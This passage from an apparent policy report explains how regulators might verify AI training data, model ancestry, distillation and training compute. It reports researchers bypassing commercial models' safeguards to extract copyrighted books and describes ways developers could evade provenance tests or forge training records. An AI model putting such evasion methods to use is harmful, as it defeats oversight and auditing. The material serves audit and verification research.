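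Another substitute is to compare a published work with its unpublished drafts. But final versions are more polished, and publishing a work changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data but kept the encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages, the model would still predict the real text better than a version about Leo Osborne. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book does not show that it was trained on the book, though some authors cited this ability when they sued OpenAI.

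It can also be unclear what counts as using a text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that an unused text may overlap heavily with the training data, while a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original. For example, a test might correctly detect that a model was trained on the reprinted New York Times articles that survived Fan and colleagues' filtering, but it would be wrong to accuse the developer of copying the newspaper's website.

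More disclosure would weaken Zhang and colleagues' objection. Banaei and colleagues found that a reference model trained on the same data in a different order worked nearly as well as their ideal one, needing 14 pairs instead of 13. But a developer who disclosed enough for someone to train such a model would already have revealed most of what the test was meant to find out. Without that disclosure, the developer has the advantage. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers disputes in which the model's owner contests the accusation and is the only party that holds the training data.

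### Markers planted in advance

Zhang and colleagues accept a kind of membership test that uses random markers. For example, a news publisher might add a random nine-digit number to the hidden code of each article. The publisher later measures the suspect model's loss on the added number and on other numbers it could have drawn. If the added number has one of the lowest losses, the developer probably trained on the article.

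The publisher can calculate the false positive rate without training another model. Suppose it drew its number at random from N possible numbers and makes an accusation only if that number is among the k with the lowest loss. If the developer didn't use the article, the model's ranking of the numbers doesn't depend on which one the publisher drew, so the chance of a false accusation is at most k/N. With a billion possible numbers and k set at 1,000, this is one in a million.

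The publisher must draw the number at random, and other people must be unlikely to quote it elsewhere. The method cannot help with works already in circulation. A developer's software for cleaning web pages may remove hidden text, and a number that appeared only once in the training data may affect the model too little to rank near the top.

A publisher with many articles could partly overcome this last problem by combining the results for all of them. If the developer used none of 1,000 marked articles, each real number would have a 50% chance of being in the better half of its ranking, so about 500 would be. The chance of 560 or more is below one in 10,000. A slight tendency for the real numbers to rank better, though far too weak to prove anything about one article, would therefore be strong evidence that the developer had used at least some of the articles.

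Watermarks work in a similar way. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and software generates or rewrites a text to include more green words than usual. A model trained on enough of this text tends to pick up the same preference. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers can detect this preference with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. That is a small share of a fine-tuning set, but few publishers could supply 5% of the text used to pretrain a large model.

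### Extracting books

The other evidence that Zhang and colleagues accept is verbatim extraction, in which a model reproduces a long passage of the disputed work. The more plausible continuations there are, the less likely a match is to be a coincidence. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", that isn't evidence that it was trained on any particular source. Suppose instead that a passage is 50 tokens long, with two equally plausible choices at each token. There are then 2^50, or about a million billion, possible passages, and the chance of getting the right one by luck after 10,000 different prompts is about one in 100 billion. This is only a rough guide, because the choices in real text are not equally likely.

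*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how far 14 open-weight models had memorised 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which it could reproduce almost word for word when given the book's first few words.

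Commercial models have safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them through their APIs in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening passage and no further text from the book. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. For the same Harry Potter book, they obtained these results:

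| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage, in words | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1 |

The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. The settings differed between models and each figure comes from a single run, so the table does not show which model had memorised the most. The Harry Potter results were also unusually high. The researchers extracted no more than 10% of the text from most of the books they tested.

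As a check, the researchers tested the models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, long after the developers had finished collecting data. None of the models could continue it. This supports their view that the models had memorised the long passages, since good guesswork should have worked on the new novel too. The method's main advantage for a regulator is that it needs only ordinary answers from a foreign API, not the probabilities behind them.

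A failed extraction is much weaker evidence. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter but sometimes complied with an identical request later, so the rest of the book may have been in its weights. With *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote scenes with the right characters and events but no passage long enough to count as extracted. It could have learned those details from the novel or from websites about it.

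A model also doesn't memorise everything it trains on. Ahmed and colleagues took 13 of the books they tested from Books3, a collection of pirated books. They could not extract any text from one of these, *The Duchess War*, from any of the four models. Perhaps none of the developers had used the book, or perhaps some had but their models had not memorised it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect a text by membership inference and how easily they could extract it, so a failure to extract a text does not rule out other traces of it.

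### Why weights cannot prove that a text was left out

A negative membership test is only weak evidence that a document was not used in training. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer used a certain document. The main test in Banaei and colleagues' experiment misses 96.2% of used documents and correctly identifies 99% of unused ones. If the result is negative, the chance that the developer used the document falls only to 0.962 ÷ (0.962 + 0.99), or about 49%.

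Better tests would help, but no test can always identify a model's training data from its weights alone, because training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2021) showed this in its analysis of machine unlearning, in which a developer removes the effect of someone's data from a model and has to prove that it has done so.

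A developer may be able to hide its use of some data by naming other data that would have changed the model in almost the same way. Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 10, and each training step moves it part of the way towards the average of a small batch of numbers. The batches {1, 5} and {2, 4} both have an average of 3, so they move the weight by the same amount. A developer that trained on {1, 5} but had no right to use the number 5 could claim to have trained on {2, 4}, and anyone who repeated the step with {2, 4} would get the same weight. In a real model, each batch of examples produces an average adjustment to the weights, and a different batch can produce almost the same one. Researchers call the search for such substitutes data forging.

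Later work suggests that forging is hard in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) treats forging as a game between a developer and a verifier. The developer wins if it can replace a batch containing the disputed data with another batch that changes the weights in the same way, within a tolerance the verifier chooses. Because of rounding errors, demanding an exact match may be unrealistic, so the verifier has to choose a tolerance large enough for honest developers to pass but not so large that forgery becomes easy.

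*The Measure of Deception* (2025) describes two earlier replies. One found that exact forging is unrealistic when a computer stores numbers with fixed precision, and the other argued that forging is difficult and that verifiers can detect it. The paper also proves that the size of the set of substitutes is at most ε^((d − r)/2), where ε is the tolerance, d is the number of dimensions in a data point, and r is roughly the number of directions in which the point can change with little effect on the update. With a tolerance of 0.01 and d − r equal to 20, this bound is 10^−20, so a randomly chosen example would practically never work.

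The result does not cover data engineered for the purpose, which is what a dishonest developer would use. The replies also rely on the verifier being able to check individual training steps, which an importing country cannot do if it has only the finished weights. A developer's training records are therefore more credible because they are hard to forge, but a regulator still cannot prove from the weights that a text was absent.

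### Which legal claims this evidence can support

The claim "this work was used" is the easiest to support. A long, distinctive passage recovered from a model is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. A German court has treated such memorised text as an infringing copy, though the ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. The evidence covers only the passages recovered, which might have come from quotations or a reprint instead of the complete work. Markers planted in a work can support the same claim when no model has memorised it. Membership inference alone is too unreliable to support an accusation about one document, but it can help with a large collection if the accuser has comparable unused documents and a good reference model.

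Nobody can establish from a finished model that "no unlawful data was used". An investigator would have to test for every work the developer had no right to use, and finding no trace of a work would be weak evidence that it wasn't used. Whether a use was lawful may also depend on how the developer got its copy, as it did in the Anthropic case, and extraction cannot show that. Markers might help in future cases. A publisher could put a different random number in each distributor's edition, and traces of one number in the model could then show which edition the developer had used. A website could similarly mark pages that it had closed to AI crawlers.

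A developer's published summary of its training data is easier to disprove than to confirm. If a developer said in its summary under California's AB 2013 that it used no copyrighted material, a few thousand words of a recent novel reproduced by the model could contradict it. The EU's template leaves more room for omissions because a provider does not have to name every website it used, so text from an unlisted website would not show that the summary was inaccurate. To confirm that a summary was complete, a regulator would need evidence that the developer had prepared during training.

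## Working out which other models a model was built from

The name of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B identifies both of its sources. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on text generated by its own R1 model. A developer who wanted to hide either source could have chosen another name.

It is comparatively easy to tell whether one model's weights came from another's, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of the original model intact. It is much harder to tell whether a model was trained on another's outputs, a practice called distillation, because the outputs are only text and the model's weights may have a separate origin. Both can matter to an importing country, because faults can pass from a model to those built from it, and the US government has accused a Chinese company of stealing American technology through distillation.

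### Comparing weights

Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers. Training changes these, but the weights of two separately trained models are unlikely to match position by position. If an examiner compares a million weights from each of two models and the weights are unrelated, their correlation will typically be about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. If one model is instead a fine-tuned copy of the other, and the changes are a tenth of the size of the original weights and unrelated to them, the correlation is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995.

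The examiner needs the weights of both models, so this method can't be used on a model available only through a foreign API. A dishonest developer can also disguise a copy by shuffling the model's internal units together with their connections, which doesn't change its behaviour because the units have no natural order. A simple comparison of the weights then fails, and the examiner must first work out which units correspond. Distillation leaves no matching weights to find, because the student can have a different size and design from its teacher.

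### Matching wrong answers

Scholars work out which old manuscript was the source of another by looking for shared mistakes, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd error independently. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, apply this idea to language models. Their method has four steps:

1. The tester gives the suspected ancestor 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public test of knowledge, with each question's options in several different orders.
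2. The tester keeps the questions on which the ancestor prefers the same wrong answer by a wide margin, whatever the order.
3. The tester discards questions on which an unrelated model often gives that wrong answer too.
4. The tester puts the best 40 questions to the suspect and counts how often its answers match the ancestor's.

In one example, the ancestor was Qwen2.5-7B. Its chat version matched it on 39 of the 40 chosen questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, a separate model from the same company, matched it on 10. With 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21, so most of the method's ability to tell descendants from separate models comes from choosing the questions well.

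Across 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. The best of four older methods detected 19.4%. Much of this gap arose because the older methods were sensitive to prompt format. When every model received plain text without a chat format, the best older method detected 81.6% and Stemma detected 89.8%.

The related models included fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions, so a match doesn't show how the suspect model was made from its ancestor. None of the models had more than 14 billion weights, and nobody tried to evade the test. A developer could evade it by training a model to answer MMLU questions differently, although private questions would make this harder. False matches are also a problem for a regulator who doesn't know which ancestor to suspect and has to check many models. At a false positive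 rate of 1%, comparing one imported model with 500 unrelated models would produce about five false matches. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma as the only basis for enforcement.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, offer a way to search a large pool of candidates for a suspect model's ancestors. They measure how much the suspect's responses differ from each candidate's over many prompts, and test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. They estimate what chance would produce by shuffling the differences among the candidates for each prompt, a thousand times. If the closest candidate passes the test, they add it to a list of probable ancestors and repeat the test on the rest. They stop when no remaining candidate passes.

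With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and had an average of 2.1 names. Given enough prompts, the method guarantees at least a 95% chance that the list contains every true ancestor in the pool, but a list of all 50 candidates would also satisfy this guarantee. The method can guarantee that the list excludes unrelated models only if every true ancestor resembles the suspect more than any unrelated model does. The experiments covered only models with up to 3 billion weights.

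### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant. Anyone relying on a similarity test could therefore accuse the wrong developer.

Their own test avoids this error by using the order of the training data. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, and models tend to remember recent examples better than early ones. Fine-tuning doesn't completely erase this pattern. The ancestor's developer can therefore measure the probability the suspect assigns to each of the ancestor's training examples, and check whether it tends to be higher for later ones. A model from a separate training run won't show this tendency, even if it trained on the same text, because its developer shuffled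 the text differently.

A very small correlation can be convincing if there are enough examples. With 100,000 examples, chance typically produces a correlation of about 1/√100,000, or 0.003. A correlation of 0.018 would arise by chance less than one time in 100 million. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, and reached about this level of confidence or better in all but six cases. They could also identify a model from published text that it had generated. They needed several hundred thousand tokens of text to do this, or only a few hundred if they repeated the last part of the ancestor's training on reshuffled data.

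The method requires the order in which the ancestor model saw its training data, which usually only its developer knows. An importing country could use the method to show that a foreign model descends from a domestic one, but if both models came from abroad, the country would need a foreign developer's help. The accuser could also cheat by sorting the data by the probabilities the suspect model assigns to it and claiming that this was the original order. A regulator should therefore accept only an order that the developer had put on record before the suspect model appeared.

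### When a model calls itself Claude

A model's origin sometimes comes out by accident. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, by cozypet, reports that in March 2026 a programmer debugging a connection to the coding tool Cursor received a reply labeled "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The label pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the origin of Cursor's new model, Composer 2. Such a label is useful evidence because it probably came from an engineer who knew what the model was, but a company can easily change it.

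A model's statement about its identity is much weaker evidence. If a foreign model calls itself Claude, it may have trained on Claude's outputs. But people post conversations with Claude online, so a model trained on ordinary web pages could also pick up the name. Claude's answers may also have reached the developer through someone else's public dataset. Or the name may come from the system prompt, as when Nief and colleagues told a Qwen model that it was ChatGPT.

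A developer who deliberately distilled Claude could remove its name from the training data with a simple search, so this clue is more likely to expose a careless developer than a secretive one.

### Testing for distillation

A student model that trains on a teacher model's answers becomes better at predicting what the teacher will write. Detecting this requires knowing how well the student would have predicted the teacher without that training. Chen and Du (2026) addressed this problem in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* by training comparison models with known histories.

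The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and made all the other models from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They collected the teacher's written reasoning on 500 questions. They then fine-tuned 50 comparison models on this reasoning and another 50 on reference answers that did not come from the teacher, using a random half of the questions for each model. They measured how well every model predicted the teacher's reasoning, token by token.

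A single question provides very little evidence of distillation. Suppose the distilled models have an average log probability of −0.5 on a question and the independent models −0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups. If the suspect model scores −0.6, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is (0.2² − 0.1²) ÷ (2 × 0.3²), or about 0.17. That score is only about 1.2 times as likely for a distilled model as for an independent one. In the experiment, tests based on a single question caught less than 10% of distilled cases at a false positive rate of 5%. But Chen and Du add up the logarithms for all 500 questions, and 500 results like this one would total about 83.

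The test compares a suspect's total with those of the 50 independent models. The p-value is (1 + k)/51, where k is the number of independent models with a total at least as high as the suspect's. If there are none, the p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, the lowest possible with 50 comparison models. At that level, the test caught every distilled suspect and flagged no independent model. When the students trained on a reworded version of the teacher's reasoning, a version of the test with 20 comparison models of each kind still caught them at a significance level of 0.05, but their scores moved closer to those of independent models.

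These results do not yet transfer to frontier models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, roughly 900 times as many as the suspect models in the experiment. To reach a p-value of one in a thousand, an investigator would have to independently fine-tune at least 999 copies of its base model, which would be extremely expensive even if Moonshot supplied the base model.

The test also assumes that the suspect trained on the questions in the test and that the investigator trained the comparison models the way the suspect was trained. The teacher's owner can guess at the questions from its logs. Imitating the training of a commercial model is much harder, because that training goes through several stages and uses data from many sources.

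An innocent developer might also have trained its model on reasoning from a different AI model, or from its own earlier model. The independent models in the experiment were trained only on reference answers, so it is unclear whether the test would clear such a developer.

### Marks in a teacher's answers

The owner of a teacher model can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking its answers the same way a publisher watermarks articles, using a secret key that determines which words are "green". This makes the answers worse, because the teacher sometimes chooses a green word over a better one.

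In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) reduce this harm to the answers by using a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student. The older method gives every green word the same boost. The new one boosts each green word in proportion to q(1 − L), where q is the probability the stand-in gives to that word and L is the total probability it gives to all green words. Suppose it gives two green words probabilities of 0.60 and 0.08, and red words the remaining 0.32. The boosts are then proportional to 0.60 × 0.32 and 0.08 × 0.32, or about 0.19 and 0.03. The unlikely word gets a small boost because forcing it into the text would spoil the answer more than it would influence a student.

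To test a suspect model, the owner measures how often it picks a green word. If half of all words are green, an unrelated model should do so about half the time. The chance that its share of green words will reach g over n choices is at most e^(−2n(g − 0.5)²). For a share of 52%, this limit is 0.45 after 1,000 choices, which is too high to count as evidence, but about one in 3,000 after 10,000 choices.

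On school mathematics problems, the new marks gave a p-value of about 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the older marks at the same teacher accuracy. They also worked when the student was a Llama model and the stand-in was a Qwen model. A p-value of 0.01 is still weak evidence for a public accusation. Larger tests or stronger marks can lower it, but stronger marks damage the answers more.

A company would therefore probably mark only its answers to suspicious accounts. The student might then train on both marked and unmarked answers, and Xu and colleagues found that the evidence weakened as the marked share fell. Marked answers could also reach an innocent developer if a customer posted them online. A positive result would show that a model had trained on marked text, but not how its developer obtained it.

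The tests require different kinds of access:

| Test | Relationship it looks for | Needed from the suspect | Needed for the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of weights | Shared weights | Weights | Weights |
| Stemma | Any descent | Written answers | Token probabilities |
| Provenance sets | Mainly shared weights | Written answers | Written answers from every candidate |
| Training order | Shared weights | Token probabilities, or estimates of them | Training data in its original order |
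| Chen and Du's test | Distillation | Written answers or token probabilities, and a base model to fine-tune | Its reasoning on questions the suspect trained on |
| Marked answers | Distillation | Written answers | Marks made in advance, and the secret key |

### Anthropic's account logs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of secretly using Claude on a massive scale to train rival models (Lichtenberg, 2026). The alleged activity took place on Anthropic's own servers. According to Just Security, the companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) notes that Anthropic called this a violation of its terms of service. Anthropic later made a similar allegation against Alibaba, involving 25,000 fraudulent accounts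 and 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks.

The average account in the February case had fewer than 700 exchanges, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. Evidence of a coordinated campaign would come mainly from patterns across many accounts, which only the company running the servers can see.

Such logs can be strong evidence that someone was collecting Claude's answers on an industrial scale. It is harder to establish who was behind accounts opened under false names, and the logs do not show that any finished model was trained on the answers. Outsiders also have to trust a company that competes with those it accuses.

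However, the logs are in the United States, so the American government can order Anthropic to produce them. A regulator could also use questions from the logs in a test like Chen and Du's.

### The accusation against Kimi K3

Reuters (2026) reported that in April the US State Department ordered a worldwide effort to draw attention to alleged theft from American AI companies by Chinese ones, including Moonshot. According to Security Management, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said in a memo that month that the White House planned to share information about large-scale foreign distillation with American AI companies. That spring, two House committees also announced a joint investigation that covered distillation and the use of Chinese models in American products.

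In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it said performed nearly as well as Anthropic's Fable model. On 21 July, SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported the first threat of penalties. The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Fable 5 and describes it as Anthropic's most powerful.

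Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, and that the platform switched quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* notes that he did not explain how the government knew K3 had been distilled. His description suggests a source such as account records or intelligence, since nobody could learn about the platform by testing K3.

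*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts called the US accusation of IP theft "political" or "reckless" and pointed to the lack of evidence. They also argued that distillation was not IP theft, because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. CyberScoop adds that American companies built their own models largely on other people's work, which critics say they took almost entirely without consent or payment.

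Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the suggestion that K3 was distilled from Fable. Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so he joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good argument that Moonshot didn't train all of K3 on Fable's outputs, but a weak one against any distillation, because a developer can pretrain a model for months and then add another model's answers during fine-tuning. A few thousand well-chosen examples may be enough to make a difference, and Moonshot could have collected those in days.

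The dates are also misleading. The US government had abruptly withdrawn Fable a month before K3's launch, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). So 1 July was when Fable returned, and Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers before the withdrawal. It could also have used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February, but that would not support the claim about Fable.

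If Anthropic had marked Fable's answers, it could check K3 for the marks directly because K3's weights are open, and it could let an independent examiner use the secret key. Without marks, the best evidence would probably be logs connecting Moonshot to particular accounts, together with signs that K3 predicted Fable's answers to those accounts unusually well.

Even a perfect test of K3 would not settle whether Moonshot had done anything wrong. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration's position could let it act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open-weight models. Kratsios accepted that distillation could be legitimate but objected to the "large-scale, covert" kind. That distinction depends on how many answers Moonshot collected, whether it had permission and whether it hid its identity. A licence or a fake account would leave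 no trace in K3's weights, just as nobody could tell from Claude's output whether Anthropic had bought or pirated a book.

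## Training compute and records made during training

The weights of a finished model also don't reveal its training compute, which the EU uses to decide which models have extra duties. A simple formula estimates it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations in training, D is the number of training tokens, and N is the number of active parameters, which are the weights the model uses to process each token. For each token, the model multiplies each active weight by another number and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, so N can be far below the total number of weights.

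Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. The file of weights is the same size in both cases because training changes the values of the weights, not their number.

### What outsiders can estimate

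Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its weights, and can usually work out from its design how many are active. The number of tokens it was trained on is much harder to guess. The Common Pile model with 7 billion weights trained on one trillion tokens, while Qwen3 8B trained on 36 trillion. The formula gives about 4 × 10^22 operations for the first and 1.7 × 10^24 for the second, so assuming that models of similar size had similar training could lead to an error of a factor of about 40. For a model behind a foreign API, an outsider usually doesn't know the number of active weights or the number of training tokens.

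The other approach is to estimate compute from the hardware. An outsider can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they achieve in practice. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If 10,000 of them run for 30 days at 40% of top speed, they do 1.04 × 10^25 operations. At 35%, they do 9.1 × 10^24. Even someone who knew the exact number of chips and days could therefore misjudge whether this model was above the 10^25 threshold.

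Reinforcement learning makes both approaches less reliable. The model has to write answers before it can learn from them, and writing a token takes about 2N operations. Suppose a developer has the model write ten answers of equal length to each problem and trains it only on the best one. For each token it trains on, the model uses 20N operations to write and 6N to learn, a total of more than four times what the formula gives. An outsider doesn't know how many answers the developer threw away.

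Synthetic data, which another model generates, causes a similar problem. If a model with 400 billion active parameters generated 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the first example, generating them took 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12, or 4 × 10^24 operations. Adding the 9 × 10^24 for training brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25, above the threshold.

### How the EU tells developers to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) settle some of these questions. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must count the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The model in the last example would therefore probably exceed the threshold.

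Developers can either track the use of their chips or calculate the number of operations from the model's design. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives the permitted error as 30%. A developer who reported 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used up to about 1.17 × 10^25, a gap almost as large as the difference between the 15-trillion-token and 20-trillion-token runs. The margin is reasonable for an honest developer because exact counts are difficult, but it blurs the threshold in practice.

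Developers must also keep records of how they made the estimate and notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. A company that modifies someone else's model may count as a provider if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says the guidelines give simpler thresholds for companies that cannot know or estimate the original figure. Many companies that build on imported models will be in that position.

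All of this relies on the developer's own account. A developer who wanted to appear below the threshold could falsify both its estimate and the supporting records, unless the records were, during training, secured against later changes.

### Committing to a training run

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code. The code also reveals practically nothing about a large file. A developer can therefore make what is called a commitment, giving a regulator the code now and the file next year. The regulator then recalculates the code, and if it matches, the file hasn't changed.

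Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a way to check a developer's account of a training run. Combined with commitments, it works like this:

1. The developer calculates a code for each item of training data. It joins these codes together, adds a number of its own choice, and calculates a single code for the result.
2. A public random number generator uses this code to set the model's starting weights and the order of the training data.
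3. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
4. The developer commits to the data, the training code and the checkpoints.
5. Later, a verifier, such as a regulator or an auditor, confirms that the starting weights and the order of the data follow from the code in step 1.
6. The verifier chooses a segment, meaning the training between two checkpoints. It loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the training on the data that the developer declared.
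7. The verifier compares the result with the developer's later checkpoint.

The two sets of weights will not match exactly, because small variations in how chips do arithmetic make every training run slightly different. The verifier therefore divides the distance between them by the average distance they moved during the segment. If both moved 10 units and ended 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. Repeated honest runs show how large an error to expect.

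Steps 1 and 2 protect against data forging. To design substitute data, a forger needs to know the model's weights at the moment it trains on that data. But replacing even one item changes the code, which changes the starting weights and reshuffles all the data. The developer can try different values for its own number, but a 32-bit number has only about 4 billion possible values, far too few to find a convenient order by luck.

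### What the checks catch

A verifier could repeat the whole training run, but as Choi and colleagues point out, a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. It has to choose a few segments to repeat, and a test that needs little computing power can help it decide which ones.

Choi and colleagues propose a test that uses little compute and relies on the model's memory of recent training data. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. If a checkpoint came from the declared data, the model's loss on that data should fall sharply at that point, relative to its loss on unused text. The verifier needs to test only 1% of the data. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute. For a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, that equals about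 1,800 H100s working at top speed for a day. Repeating segments of the training run takes additional compute.

Several ways of cheating were tested. In one, the developer joins two training runs, presenting the early checkpoints of a clean run as the history of a model that began with undisclosed data. The weights jump at the join, and the later model shows no memorization of the data reported before it. A developer can hide the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints, but these fail the memorization test because no training produced them. The test also detected cases where the developer claimed to have used data that it had left out, even when the missing data was only 5% of a training segment.

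Secret additions are harder to detect, and they matter most for a rule against using certain data. The memory test cannot find them because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. When the researchers added 5% of undeclared computer code to a single segment, the weights moved unusually far, and repeating the segment confirmed that something was wrong. If a developer spreads the additions across many segments, the verifier can also catch them by repeating segments chosen at random. For example, if 200 of a run's 1,000 segments contain undeclared data, a random choice of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one of them.

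The chances of detecting small amounts of data are much lower. A hundred thousand pirated novels of 130,000 tokens each would come to 13 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token run. They could all fit in one segment out of 1,000, and repeating ten segments chosen at random would have a 1% chance of including that one. Choi and colleagues accept that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations, or a few examples planted to give a model hidden behaviour. The method is much better suited to checking the amount of training and the bulk of the data.

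It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during training, so the developer cannot commit to that data in advance. This gap has become more serious since 2023, as more of the progress in AI has come from the later stages of training.

The experiments were small too. The main model was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and the largest had 1 billion. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 operations by the formula, and the 1.2 × 10^25 example is nearly two million times larger. The memory effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but it weakened towards the end of training.

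A foreign developer might refuse to take part, because the verifier would see its data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks in a secure data centre that both sides trust and that has no connection to outside networks. The verifier also needs hardware like the developer's. If it lacks such hardware, the developer could repeat a segment of training and save checkpoints closer together, until the pieces are small enough for the verifier to check.

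### Runs that nobody declared

Checks like these test a developer's account of a training run, but a developer could also train a model in secret and give no account. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed using the chips to find such runs.

During a large training run, each chip holds part of the model's weights. Under Shavit's proposal, the chip's built-in software would save a copy of that part at random times and record its hash, a short code computed from the weights. The timing would be random so that the developer could not swap in different weights just before a copy is made. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce the record of a training run that led to those weights. If it could not, the inspectors would have found an undeclared run.

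The number of inspections depends on how large the run is compared with the developer's stock of chips. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run, assuming H100s that save a copy every ten days on average:

| Size limit, in operations | Owner has 1,000 chips | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
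| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | Too few chips for such a run | 60 | 6,020 |

The figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, so a developer who exceeded it slightly might escape detection. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to monitor 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs of about 10^25 operations. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Inspectors would have more to do as chips become faster and more numerous, because a forbidden run would then need a smaller share of them.

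The calculation assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are, so Shavit would have governments track each one from the factory. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and many lacked the necessary security features. Governments might not be able to upgrade or even locate them. Some chips are used for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit would exempt a share of them until someone finds a reliable way to tell this work from training.

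An importing country could not set up such a system alone. It would need an agreement with the country where the developer's chips are, or a common requirement set by the few countries that make such chips.

### A neutral platform that signs the record

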